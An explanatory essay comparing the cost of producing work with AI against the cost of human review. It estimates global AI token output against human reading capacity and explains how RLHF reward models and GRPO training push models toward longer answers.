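# When producing work becomes cheaper than reading it: AI output and the limits of human review

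## What does it cost to produce a piece of work, and what does it cost to check it?

Review means examining a finished piece of work to decide whether to accept it. Editors review manuscripts, auditors review accounts, and in most software companies a second programmer reviews each change before it goes into the product. The work under review, called an *artifact*, may be a document, a program, a proof or a data analysis. For most of history, an artifact took far longer to make than to review, so one experienced person could take responsibility for the work of several others.

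Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have upset this arrangement. They read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and the companies that run them charge by the token. Many now work as agents, which pursue a goal set by a person over many steps, searching files, running programs and revising drafts with little further direction. People still have to decide which results to accept. Review is therefore part of oversight, people's ability to know what AI systems have done, judge it, and stop or correct it.

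The *cost ratio*, the hours it takes to produce a piece of work divided by the hours it takes to check it, has changed. At a ratio of 10, one reviewer can keep up with ten producers, but at a ratio below 1, a reviewer cannot keep up with even one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) points out that a plausible scientific paper used to require expertise, data and repeated revision, which kept a good deal of careless work from reaching reviewers.

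### A report of 10,000 words

Marc Brysbaert, a psychologist at Ghent University, pooled 190 studies with 17,887 participants and found an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, according to Warren (2019), in *Most comprehensive review to date finds the average person’s reading speed*. At that speed, a 10,000-word report takes 42 minutes to read. Studies that used very short passages gave speeds from about 100 to nearly 400 words a minute, but longer texts gave results closer to the average. Brysbaert included only people reading for pleasure or comprehension. Someone looking for mistakes will read more slowly, so 42 minutes is best treated as a minimum.

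Writing has no comparable standard rate, since much of the time goes into finding out what to write. Typing the report would alone take 2 hours and 47 minutes at 60 words a minute without pauses. Suppose that a professional finishes 500 words an hour, research included, which is fairly generous for technical work. The report then takes 20 hours. At $50 an hour, it costs $1,000 to write and $35 to read once, a ratio of about 29.

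If a model writes the report instead, its ten thousand words come to about 13,300 tokens. The product page for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, among the strongest public models in late 2026, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the text costs 53 cents. OpenAI charges $50 per million for GPT-6 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, or 67 cents and 13 cents for the same length. At 53 cents, the cost of production falls by a factor of nearly 1,900 while the cost of reading stays the same. The cost ratio therefore drops from 29 to about 0.015, which means reading the report once costs 66 times as much as generating it.

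The 53 cents understates the cost of production, because an agent also uses tokens to read source files, draft, and start again. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, ran the model GLM 5.2 as an agent on 220 professional tasks. Their figures for value before and after running costs differ by $1.92 a task. A person also has to tell the agent what to do, and ten minutes of that person's time costs about $8. With these costs included, the report costs about $10 to produce and $35 to read. Reading still costs more than producing, but by a factor of three or four rather than the 66 suggested by the token price alone. The two costs would be equal if the person spent around 40 minutes on the instructions, which is not unusual for a difficult report.

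### A thousand lines of code

Programmers have measured code inspection for decades because reviewers who go too fast miss defects. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who had logged their own work while training in the Personal Software Process. They recommended reviewing no more than 200 lines an hour, and reviewers who kept to that limit found more than half of the defects. At that pace, a change of 1,000 lines takes at least five hours to review, and a sizeable share of its defects may remain.

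*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, in AgileConnection, gives a faster limit. It summarises a study of 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco, carried out by the maker of the review software. It recommends that reviewers read at most 400 to 500 lines an hour, with no more than 400 lines and about an hour in one sitting. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The vendor had a product to sell, and the summary doesn't explain the statistical method, which is in a book. Even at this faster limit, the 1,000 lines would take two hours or more, spread over three sittings.

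Rates for writing code vary so much with the difficulty of the program that a single figure would mislead, but we can estimate how fast a developer would have to write for checking to be slower. At the review pace that Kemerer and Paulk recommend, the developer would have to produce more than 200 finished lines an hour, or over three a minute, including design and debugging. Hardly anyone sustains that by hand. The programmer Armin Ronacher opens his essay *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) with a similar observation: "Historically, writing code was slower than reviewing code." He adds that it may not have felt that way, because changes sat in a queue until somebody picked them up. Most of the delay was waiting rather than reviewing.

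If a line of code is ten tokens, a model can produce a thousand lines for 40 cents at Anthropic's price. Inspecting them takes five hours, which costs $250 at $50 an hour. If the agent uses a hundred times as many tokens on failed attempts and tests as it leaves in the finished code, production costs $40, still less than a sixth of what inspection costs.

Long tasks can narrow the gap. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of other people's measurements, cites a benchmark of very long programming tasks on which agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. At the Fable 5.2 prices, an attempt would cost about $5 if nearly all of the tokens were stored text that the model read again, and about $1,100 if the model wrote every one. But checking also takes up the author's time, in addition to the reviewer's. Bhati cites a figure from Google that, after sending a change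 for review, its author spends an average of about 60 minutes of active work getting it through.

### What experts took in practice

Both examples use assumed rates for the writer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) recorded times for both producing and checking work. It is a collection of tasks from 44 occupations, set by professionals with 14 years of experience on average. Zeinali and colleagues later used its 220 public tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes to make the average deliverable, at a cost of $361 in wages. Another expert needed 109 minutes, or $86, to assess a model's version. Human production thus cost about four times as much as checking. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, produced a deliverable for about 76 cents, less than a hundredth of the cost of checking it.

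Professional review seems to involve much more than reading the work once. In the example of the report, one read-through took 3.5 percent of the writing time, whereas the GDPval experts took 27 percent as long to assess work as it took people to produce it.

How much of the 76-cent price reaches the user? Patwardhan and colleagues worked this out for a simple routine in which an expert runs the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result falls short. Write *M* for the model's cost, *R* for the cost of review, *H* for the cost of the human work, and *w* for the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's version to the expert's. The expected cost is

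*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

With the average figures for GPT-5 this gives $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, in place of $361.

| Model | Tasks on which graders preferred its work | How many times cheaper than the expert, without review | How many times cheaper, with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
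| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

GPT-4o cost about 7 cents a task, yet an expert who used it in this way would still have spent more than one who ignored it, and a lower model price could not have changed that. If GPT-5 had been free, the total would have fallen by 76 cents. Better work from the model does reduce the total, because it raises *w* and experts redo fewer tasks. But if *w* reached 1 and experts still reviewed every deliverable, the routine would cost $87 a task, about a quarter of the unaided price, and that could not fall further without shorter reviews.

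The figure of 109 minutes may be too high, because it measures graders' first encounter with a task, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect review to speed up with practice. They also included no cost for reviewing the human expert's work, although most firms would review it. However, their calculation may understate the cost of using AI because it leaves out the occasional disastrous error that gets through. A later comparison by Zeinali and colleagues suggests that the savings in practice are moderate. In their weighted figures, experts who used AI spent about 23 percent less time than experts who worked alone, including time for instructions, review and correction.

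### Cost per word and growth with length

Writing and reading both take time in proportion to length. If a document has *n* words, it costs *p* × *n* to produce and *c* × *n* to read, so the cost ratio is *p*/*c* whatever the length. In the example of the report, *c* is about a third of a cent per word, while *p* is 10 cents for a human writer and about five thousandths of a cent for the model. The ratio inverted because *p* fell, and a further change in either price could move it again.

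This may seem odd to readers who know the P versus NP problem, in which checking seems to be the easy part. The problem concerns how the number of steps in a computation grows as the question gets longer. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than the length of the question raised to some fixed power. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check within such a limit. Everything in P is also in NP. Nobody has settled whether everything in NP is also in P, which would mean that a computer could quickly solve whatever it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that it is not. The usual example is a large jigsaw puzzle, where one look shows whether the pieces fit, but there may be astronomically many arrangements to try.

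Aaronson (2017), in *P =? NP*, discusses the common complaint that growth rates don't show how many steps a problem of practical size will take. Exponential growth is usually considered impractical and polynomial growth practical. But for an input of a million symbols, an exponential algorithm that takes 1.0000001 to the power *n* steps needs only one or two, while a polynomial algorithm that takes *n* to the power 1,000 steps needs a number with about 6,000 zeros. Aaronson replies that such algorithms rarely turn up, and that growth rates are a fair guide to practical difficulty for most problems that people care about. He also defends growth rates as the part of a problem's difficulty that stays the same when machines change. The cost of a single document, by contrast, depends on the machine, the year and the wage.

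A Sudoku solution can take longer to check than to produce when a computer solves the puzzle and a person checks the answer. If the grid can be any size, finding a solution is among the hardest problems in NP, while checking one is easy. Yet a laptop fills an ordinary nine-by-nine grid in a fraction of a second, and a person needs a minute or more to check its rows, columns and boxes. This has no bearing on P versus NP, because the theory compares the two tasks for the same kind of machine and doesn't account for the cost of paying a human reviewer.

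The theory also doesn't cover most work. As Aaronson writes, the question concerns "only creativity whose fruits can quickly be verified by computer programs." No program can certify that a market analysis is sound. A model that writes 10,000 fluent words has only produced something that looks like a market analysis, which is much easier than producing a correct one. Complexity theory didn't predict that producing such text would take less effort than reading it, but doesn't rule it out either. Reading effort has a lower limit because a reviewer who skips a passage can miss an error in it.

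### Reading, understanding and verifying

So far, "checking" has mostly meant reading the text once, which takes the least effort of the three levels of checking. A person has read a report when they reach the end, understood it when they can explain how the conclusions follow from the evidence, and verified it when they have established that the evidence exists and supports the conclusions.

Understanding a paper takes more work than reading it because the prose leaves out some of the structure of the argument. Ma describes an author who holds in mind a network of claims, the evidence for each, and the assumptions that connect them. To write the paper, the author flattens this network into a sequence of sentences. A reviewer has to rebuild it by finding the central claims, which may appear in slightly different forms in the abstract and the conclusion, matching each to its evidence, and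 recovering unstated assumptions. Ma adds that there may have been no such network behind machine-written text, in which case the reviewer is looking for a structure that the text only appears to have.

If the 10,000-word report contains 100 factual claims, and opening the source and comparing it takes five minutes for each, verification takes more than eight hours. That costs about $417, twelve times the cost of reading. Reading and verifying together cost a little less than half the $1,000 a human author's report costs to produce, but about 850 times the 53 cents the model's report costs. Full verification was expensive even for human work, so few readers attempted it and most relied on the author's competence and the visible effort in the work. Spending the time doesn't always give certainty either. The GDPval graders took over an hour for an average comparison, and Patwardhan and colleagues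 found that two experts agreed on which deliverable was better only 71 percent of the time.

At this level, the cost of checking can stop being proportional to length. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, models the cost of verification as a fixed base plus a term that may grow faster than length. Checking for consistency is a simple example. A report of 500 sentences contains about 125,000 pairs of sentences that might contradict each other, and a report of 1,000 contains about 500,000, so doubling the length quadruples the pairs. No reviewer compares them all, and a straight read-through tends to miss a figure on page 3 that conflicts with one on page 19. Splitting the report among several reviewers makes such errors harder to catch.

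As Ma notes, an author works out an argument once, but everyone who later verifies it has to reconstruct it. Even when writing a report took 29 times as long as reading it, 29 readers together spent as much time on it as the author did. Organisations kept the total down by having one trusted reviewer check for everyone else, which works as long as that reviewer has enough time.

Some claims are far easier to verify than others. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on two costs: a cost of automation that falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, and a cost of verification that stays high because it depends on human time and experience. They argue that AI products caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can judge such output in seconds. That explanation is reasonable, but these were also among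 the first things the models could do well. Their cost of verification includes the wait for feedback, which accounts for most of the cost for some artifacts. Anyone can confirm that two given numbers multiply to a third, but nobody can fully verify a forecast of sales in five years' time until then, even though it may be easy to read and understand.

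## How much do AI systems write, and how much can people read?

If there are enough people to read AI-written reports, it matters little that each report takes longer to read than to generate. The world has more than five billion literate adults, which may be enough. Nobody has measured how many words AI systems write or people read in a day, but company disclosures allow a rough estimate of AI output, and a few assumptions give an estimate of human reading.

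### From tokens processed to words written

Google's models processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in the spring of 2024, 480 trillion a year later, and more than 3,200 trillion by May 2026, according to *I/O 2026* by the company's chief executive (Pichai, 2026). That last figure is about 105 trillion a day. Roughly a quarter of the May 2026 total, 19 billion tokens a minute, went through Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. By late October the API was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up from 7 billion a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

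China's statistics bureau counted 100 billion tokens a day nationwide at the start of 2024 and about 140 trillion in March 2026, or 100,000 per person, according to TechRadar's *Today, the token economy is emerging*. Three months later the reported number was above 500 trillion, but most of that jump seems to come from a change of definition. *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), a set of charts from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), puts the June figure at 175 trillion on the official core measure and 500 trillion on a broader estimate that covers more of the industry.

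All of these figures are for tokens *processed*, which includes both a model's input and its output. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) notes that agents repeatedly reread their context as they work, which inflates the input. If an agent takes 50 steps with a 10,000-word report in its context, the report's 13,300 tokens are counted 50 times, which adds 665,000 input tokens to the total.

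Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide, or about 440 trillion a day. The broader Chinese figure alone is larger than this world total, probably because the two cover different dates and different kinds of use. A reasonable range for the middle of 2026 is therefore 440 trillion to 1 quadrillion tokens a day. The upper figure assumes 500 trillion for China, 105 trillion for Google and about 400 trillion for everyone else.

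*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. By late 2025, the average request had over 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, so output made up about 6 percent of the total. The share is likely lower for programming, where input often exceeded 20,000 tokens. The analyst Thompson (2026) assumes an output share of 25 percent, which he describes as typical of chat. He supports this by comparing an output figure for OpenAI with a processing total for Google, which is weak evidence for the share at either company. But 25 percent can serve as an upper limit.

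Six percent of the lower total is about 27 trillion tokens a day, and 25 percent of the higher one is 250 trillion. At three quarters of a word per token, AI systems were writing between 21 and 188 trillion words a day in mid-2026. That ratio is for English prose, while code and Chinese text have different ratios, and some of the tokens represent images or sound.

### A check from the hardware

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips were running one large open model, Kimi K2.6. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, with roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. To answer a request, the chips first process the whole prompt at once, and the speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast they do arithmetic. They then produce the answer one token at a time. Memory speed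 matters more in this stage because the chips must fetch the model and its stored record of the prompt from memory for each token. Epoch AI calculated the time for both stages, allowing for the overlap between them, and scaled the results down to match 111 measured runs because real systems fall short of the theoretical maximum.

How much these chips could write depends heavily on the length of the prompt. With answers of 1,000 tokens, they could write 20 billion tokens a second if prompts averaged 8,000 tokens, 6 billion at 25,000 and 500 million at 128,000. An agent working through a large program can easily reach prompts of 128,000 tokens.

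Epoch AI estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 47 percent of some 30 million, used it as heavily as people at Meta or Apple. Meta's staff averaged roughly 1 million output tokens a day each, based on Epoch AI's assumptions about prompt length. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. This scenario is hypothetical and covers only one profession.

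Between 27 and 250 trillion tokens a day is 320 million to 2.9 billion a second, which falls inside Epoch AI's range for demand. This agreement gives the estimate only slight support, because ranges this wide were likely to overlap.

Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing around tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. If so, chip supply will eventually limit growth in output. It may already be doing so at Google, since Pichai (2026) told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company was still short of supply.

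### How much people read

We can estimate how much people read in a day by multiplying the number of literate adults by the minutes each spends reading and the words each reads per minute. All three inputs are assumptions. About three quarters of the world's 8.3 billion people are 15 or older, and nearly nine in ten of those can read, which gives between 5 and 5.5 billion readers. In the low case, each person reads for 20 minutes a day at 200 words a minute. In the high case, each reads for two hours a day, including reading at work and on phones, at 240 words a minute, which is close to the average for adults reading English.

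| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that AI systems process in a day | 440 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Share that is output | 6% | 25% |
| **Words that AI systems write in a day** | **21 trillion** | **188 trillion** |
| Literate adults | 5 billion | 5.5 billion |
| Minutes of reading a day | 20 | 120 |
| Words a minute | 200 | 240 |
| **Words that people read in a day** | **20 trillion** | **158 trillion** |

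The ranges for AI writing and human reading nearly coincide, but only by accident of the assumptions. If we take the low case for writing and the high case for reading, AI systems write about an eighth of what people read. With the high case for writing and the low case for reading, they write nine times as much as people read. We therefore can't tell from these estimates whether AI systems were already writing more than people read by mid-2026.

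Whether AI output exceeds what people can read will not stay in doubt for long, because the amount people read hardly grows. Even if AI output is now only an eighth of that amount, it would catch up in about 11 months if it grew tenfold a year, and in about 20 months if it grew only as fast as Epoch AI estimates supply is growing. More reading would not help much. If all 5.5 billion people read for eight hours a day, they would read 634 trillion words a day, and AI output in the high case would reach that after one year at the slower growth rate. People also spend most of their reading time on text by other people, so only part of these totals is available for machine-written text.

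Thompson instead compares AI output with the words people speak and write. He takes about 13,000 spoken words a day per person from the latest study that recorded people's speech, and adds 3,000 for typing and writing. Across 8.3 billion people, this comes to 133 trillion words a day, or about 176 trillion tokens. He counts infants as producing as many words as adults, and the 3,000 is his own estimate. In February 2026 he projected that AI output would overtake this total by June. Whether it did depends almost entirely on what share of the tokens AI systems process is output. If the share is 25 percent, they would have to process about 700 trillion tokens a day, which was plausible by June. If it is 6 percent, they would have to process 2.8 quadrillion, and no published figure is close to that. Speech makes up four fifths of Thompson's total. By his figures, people write only about 25 trillion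 words a day, and AI systems had probably passed that already.

### One agent and one reader

An agent that writes 100 tokens a second without stopping produces 8.64 million tokens in 24 hours, or nearly 6.5 million words. At 238 words a minute, one person would need about 57 eight-hour days to read them all.

The speed is realistic. In August 2026, Chinese models averaged 78 tokens a second and leading foreign ones 113, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a summary of monitoring by a Chinese state research institute. Some of the strongest models are slower. Epoch AI's spot checks in May mostly found speeds between 30 and 60 tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second, the reader would need 20 days.

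The assumption that an agent writes without stopping is much less realistic, because agents spend much of their time reading files and waiting for programs to finish. By Guancha's figures, a coding agent that runs for a whole day uses up to 7 million tokens, most of them input. With 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the agent writes about 270,000 tokens. Reading them takes 14 hours, or less than two working days instead of 57.

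But one person can run many agents. By Epoch AI's figure, AI systems write 1 million tokens a day for the average Meta employee, who would need more than six working days to read them. Thompson lists an OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. If the ratio of input to output were the same, reading one day's output would take about 20 years of working days.

### Tokens that nobody reads

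Nobody at Meta or OpenAI tries to read all this, and most of it doesn't need to be read. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and providers count this text, measured in reasoning tokens, as output even when users never see it. Agents also write *tool calls*, which tell another program to open a file or run a search.

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that token totals mostly measure computing effort. It cites an analysis in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the model before it, so the total could rise even if users asked the same questions as before. Video distorts the totals even more. Guancha reports that a 90-second episode of an AI-made drama takes 5 to 10 million tokens, as much as a coding agent uses in a day.

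The number of tokens a system processes differs from the number it generates, and both differ from the number meant for a reader. No company publishes the number meant for a reader, but it can be estimated from data reported by Aubakirova and colleagues. They found that output per request on OpenRouter rose from about 150 tokens to 400 in less than two years, and they attribute most of the increase to reasoning. If visible answers stayed at 150 tokens, reasoning made up about 60 percent of the output. The remaining 40 percent is an upper limit on the share meant for readers, because it still includes tool calls. In the low case, people would have at most 11 trillion tokens a day to read, or one in every 40 that the systems process.

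Much AI output goes straight to someone who wants to read it. In a survey of Chinese users that Guancha cites, 76 percent used AI to answer questions, twice as many as used it to write text. An everyday answer takes about 1,000 tokens in all, and the person who asked can read as much of it as they want. More than 2.5 billion people a month see the AI summaries in Google's search results, according to Pichai. Together, these answers and summaries amount to an enormous quantity of text, but each reader gets only a little of it and usually isn't accountable to anyone else for it. The summaries may still be wrong, and people may believe them, but a lack of reading time isn't the main reason.

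### Output that someone must answer for

Oversight depends on how much of the output someone must answer for, which is less than the total. A company answers for the code in its product, a doctor for a discharge letter, and an accountant for the figures in a filing. A paragraph about a drug's side effects counts if a hospital is about to print it on a leaflet, but not if a curious person asked for it. Only readers qualified to judge the work count, and there are far fewer than five billion of them.

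The part of AI output that someone has to be responsible for may be growing faster than the rest. Programming rose from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year, although OpenRouter attracts developers, so its traffic isn't typical of all AI use. Inside Google, AI tools for developers processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion by May, according to Pichai. Most of these tokens were surely input and discarded attempts, but the rest go into software that Google is responsible for.

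Nobody knows what share of the output people must answer for, but reviewing even a small share would take many people. Suppose it is 1 percent of the 11 trillion tokens a day, or 110 billion. Reading them once would take about 720,000 people working full time. If they were all code, at ten tokens a line, reviewing them at Kemerer and Paulk's recommended limit of 200 lines an hour would take nearly 7 million people, almost a quarter of the world's software engineers. If the share were 5 percent, reviewing that much code would take more software engineers than there are.

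## Why do language models write at such length?

If a model took 20,000 words to make the same points as the earlier 10,000-word report, the cost of reading would rise by $35, to $70, but the cost of generating the text would rise by only 53 cents. The person running the model therefore has little reason to keep the report short, and two common kinds of training can make the model write more.

### Training on human preferences

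After a language model learns to predict text and imitate example answers, developers often continue with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If people choose the longer answer slightly more often than not, the reward model can learn to score answers higher for being longer.

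Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured this effect in Llama 7B, a small open model, in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They used three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions, votes on answers to technical questions, and machine-made comparisons of chat replies. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

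| | General questions | Technical questions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens per answer before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens per answer after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the original model after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
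| Win rate after training for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On the general questions, raters only mildly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most comparisons. The few it learned easily were mostly ones the longer answer had won, which greatly amplified the small bias in the data.

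For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest score to answers of a chosen length. The results were about as good as those of ordinary RLHF. Training for length must have changed the answers in other ways too, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48 percent of the time on general questions. The judges were AI systems, which have their own length bias.

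In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the bias toward longer answers. AlpacaEval is a test in which a model answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline. The baseline answers also came from GPT-4 Turbo, so it scored 50 percent against itself. When the researchers told the answering model to give as much detail as possible, its score rose to 64.3 percent, and when they told it to be concise but still include all the necessary information, its score fell to 22.9 percent.

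They corrected for length by fitting a formula to the judge's choices:

*P*(win) = logistic(*model* + *length* + *instruction*)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The three terms represent the model's quality, the difference in length between the two answers, and the instruction's difficulty. The length term levels off, so a huge difference counts for only a little more than a large one. Setting this term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

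With this correction, the scores became 41.9 percent for concise answers, 50 for normal ones and 51.6 for detailed ones. Concise answers still scored about eight points below normal ones, either because they left out something useful or because the correction was incomplete. The correction also raised the model ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

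These results are for models that are long out of date, and newer reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. The DeBERTa model chose the correct solution 84 percent of the time when it was verbose but only 50 percent when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One, based on Llama 8B, chose it 81 percent of the time when it was concise and 56 percent when it was verbose.

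### Training on answers that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer, so developers can train a model without a reward model that predicts human preferences. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero this way, using *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth came from a flaw in GRPO's formula.

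For each question, the model writes a group of *G* answers. Training then maximises

*J* = (1/*G*) × Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × Σₜ min(*r*ᵢₜ × *A*ᵢ, clip(*r*ᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*ᵢ)

averaged over questions, or equivalently minimises the loss −*J*. Here |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer *i*. The ratio *r*ᵢₜ compares the probability that the model now gives to token *t* with the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip function limits this ratio to a narrow range around 1, which discourages large changes in a single update. The *advantage*, *A*ᵢ, measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

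*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

The reward *R*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A positive advantage makes every token in the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes them all less likely.

Suppose that the model writes four answers, two right and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. At the start of the update every ratio is 1. Leaving out the factor 1/*G*, which is the same for both, the penalty is

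- −1/100 = −0.01 per token for the short wrong answer
- −1/1,000 = −0.001 per token for the long wrong answer.

The model thus learns to avoid the short wrong answer much more strongly than the long one, and its later mistakes tend to be longer. Both answers receive the same total penalty, whereas the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning applies the full advantage to each token, however many there are, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

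Dividing the reward by length favours short answers among the correct ones, because they get more reward per token. The net effect on length therefore depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. In an experiment in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct ones, which suggests that the wrong answers cause most of the increase.

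The correction by Liu and colleagues, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which gave extra weight to questions that were very easy or very hard. With a constant of 1,000, each token in both wrong answers gets a penalty of −0.5/1,000, or −0.0005.

They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5 1.5B, another small model. Both reached similar accuracy, but wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, answers kept growing even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Answers also grew longer with Dr. GRPO, so some of the growth probably came with better reasoning.

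The same division by length appeared in all five open-source versions they examined of PPO, an older training method, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, lists Dr. GRPO among the standard fixes. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their exact formulas, so it is unclear how much this flaw contributes to the length of those models' output.

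### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

Measurements of total output include hidden reasoning, so they can't show how much text a model gives people to read. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites Epoch AI figures in which average output on benchmark questions grew about 2.2-fold a year for models without a reasoning stage and fivefold a year for reasoning models.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured only the visible part of the output. They gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, and counted the characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored best, with a typical excess of 23 characters. GPT-5.2 had a typical excess of 87 characters with its reasoning mode off and 90 with it on, and the difference between the two modes is well within the margin of error.

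Newer models were slightly wordier, but release date explained only about 4 percent of the variation in length. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter", while DeepSeek-V3.2 added the planet's diameter, mass and composition, a note on its Great Red Spot, and a closing summary. All of it was correct, but someone checking the answer would have had to verify several facts instead of one.

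The excess is much larger in professional work. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), experts' reference answers averaged 536 words, while those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. At 238 words a minute, an average Sonnet answer takes nearly ten minutes to read, compared with just over two for an expert's. Most of the extra text was headings, background and step-by-step discussion of undisputed points. Only GPT-5.4-mini, at about 350 words, wrote less than the experts.

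Hidden reasoning can also affect the style of visible answers. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models, reports that adding long reasoning examples to the chat version's training raised its science and maths scores but also led to internal monologue and repeated changes of mind in its answers. The developers considered this style unsuitable for a chat model.

### Is generated code too long?

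The evidence on code is mixed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, concludes that models write more than they need to. It describes a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. The code became more verbose in most runs. Instructions to write good code made it less verbose at the start but did not slow the increase. According to the review, nobody has directly measured whether long reasoning leads to long code.

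*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that the most common problems in generated code were excessive complexity and redundant comments. Human-written code more often lacked explanation.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-generated code had only roughly half as many lines as human code. The likely reason is that the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. Such code takes less time to read, but a reviewer has to notice what is missing, which may be harder than skipping a redundant comment. Pull requests (code changes submitted for review) do tend to be larger when AI writes them, but that may be because the agent took on more work.

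### What it costs to make answers shorter

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to limit length during RLHF. A direct penalty on length made training fail on two of their three datasets. On the third, it cut the average chat reply from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred the penalised model's replies to those from ordinary RLHF only 44 percent of the time. Excluding very long answers from training worked better on general questions, where it reduced the average from 230 tokens to 127 with no significant loss in preference.

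The best result came from removing comparisons from the data for technical questions until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The average answer fell from 257 tokens to 148, and judges preferred the new model 57 percent of the time. The same method did worse on chat replies.

Under GRPO, a reward for short answers can also teach a model to give short wrong answers, as *EFRame* (2025) explains. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same accuracy reward, so only the length reward separates them. Suppose there are two wrong answers and the shorter one gets a bonus of 0.02. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the shorter answer has an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, the same values as for a right and a wrong answer in the earlier example.

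A better-designed length reward need not reduce accuracy. *RPO* (2026) combined such a reward with a new way of training on partial reasoning, and reached higher accuracy than GRPO on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

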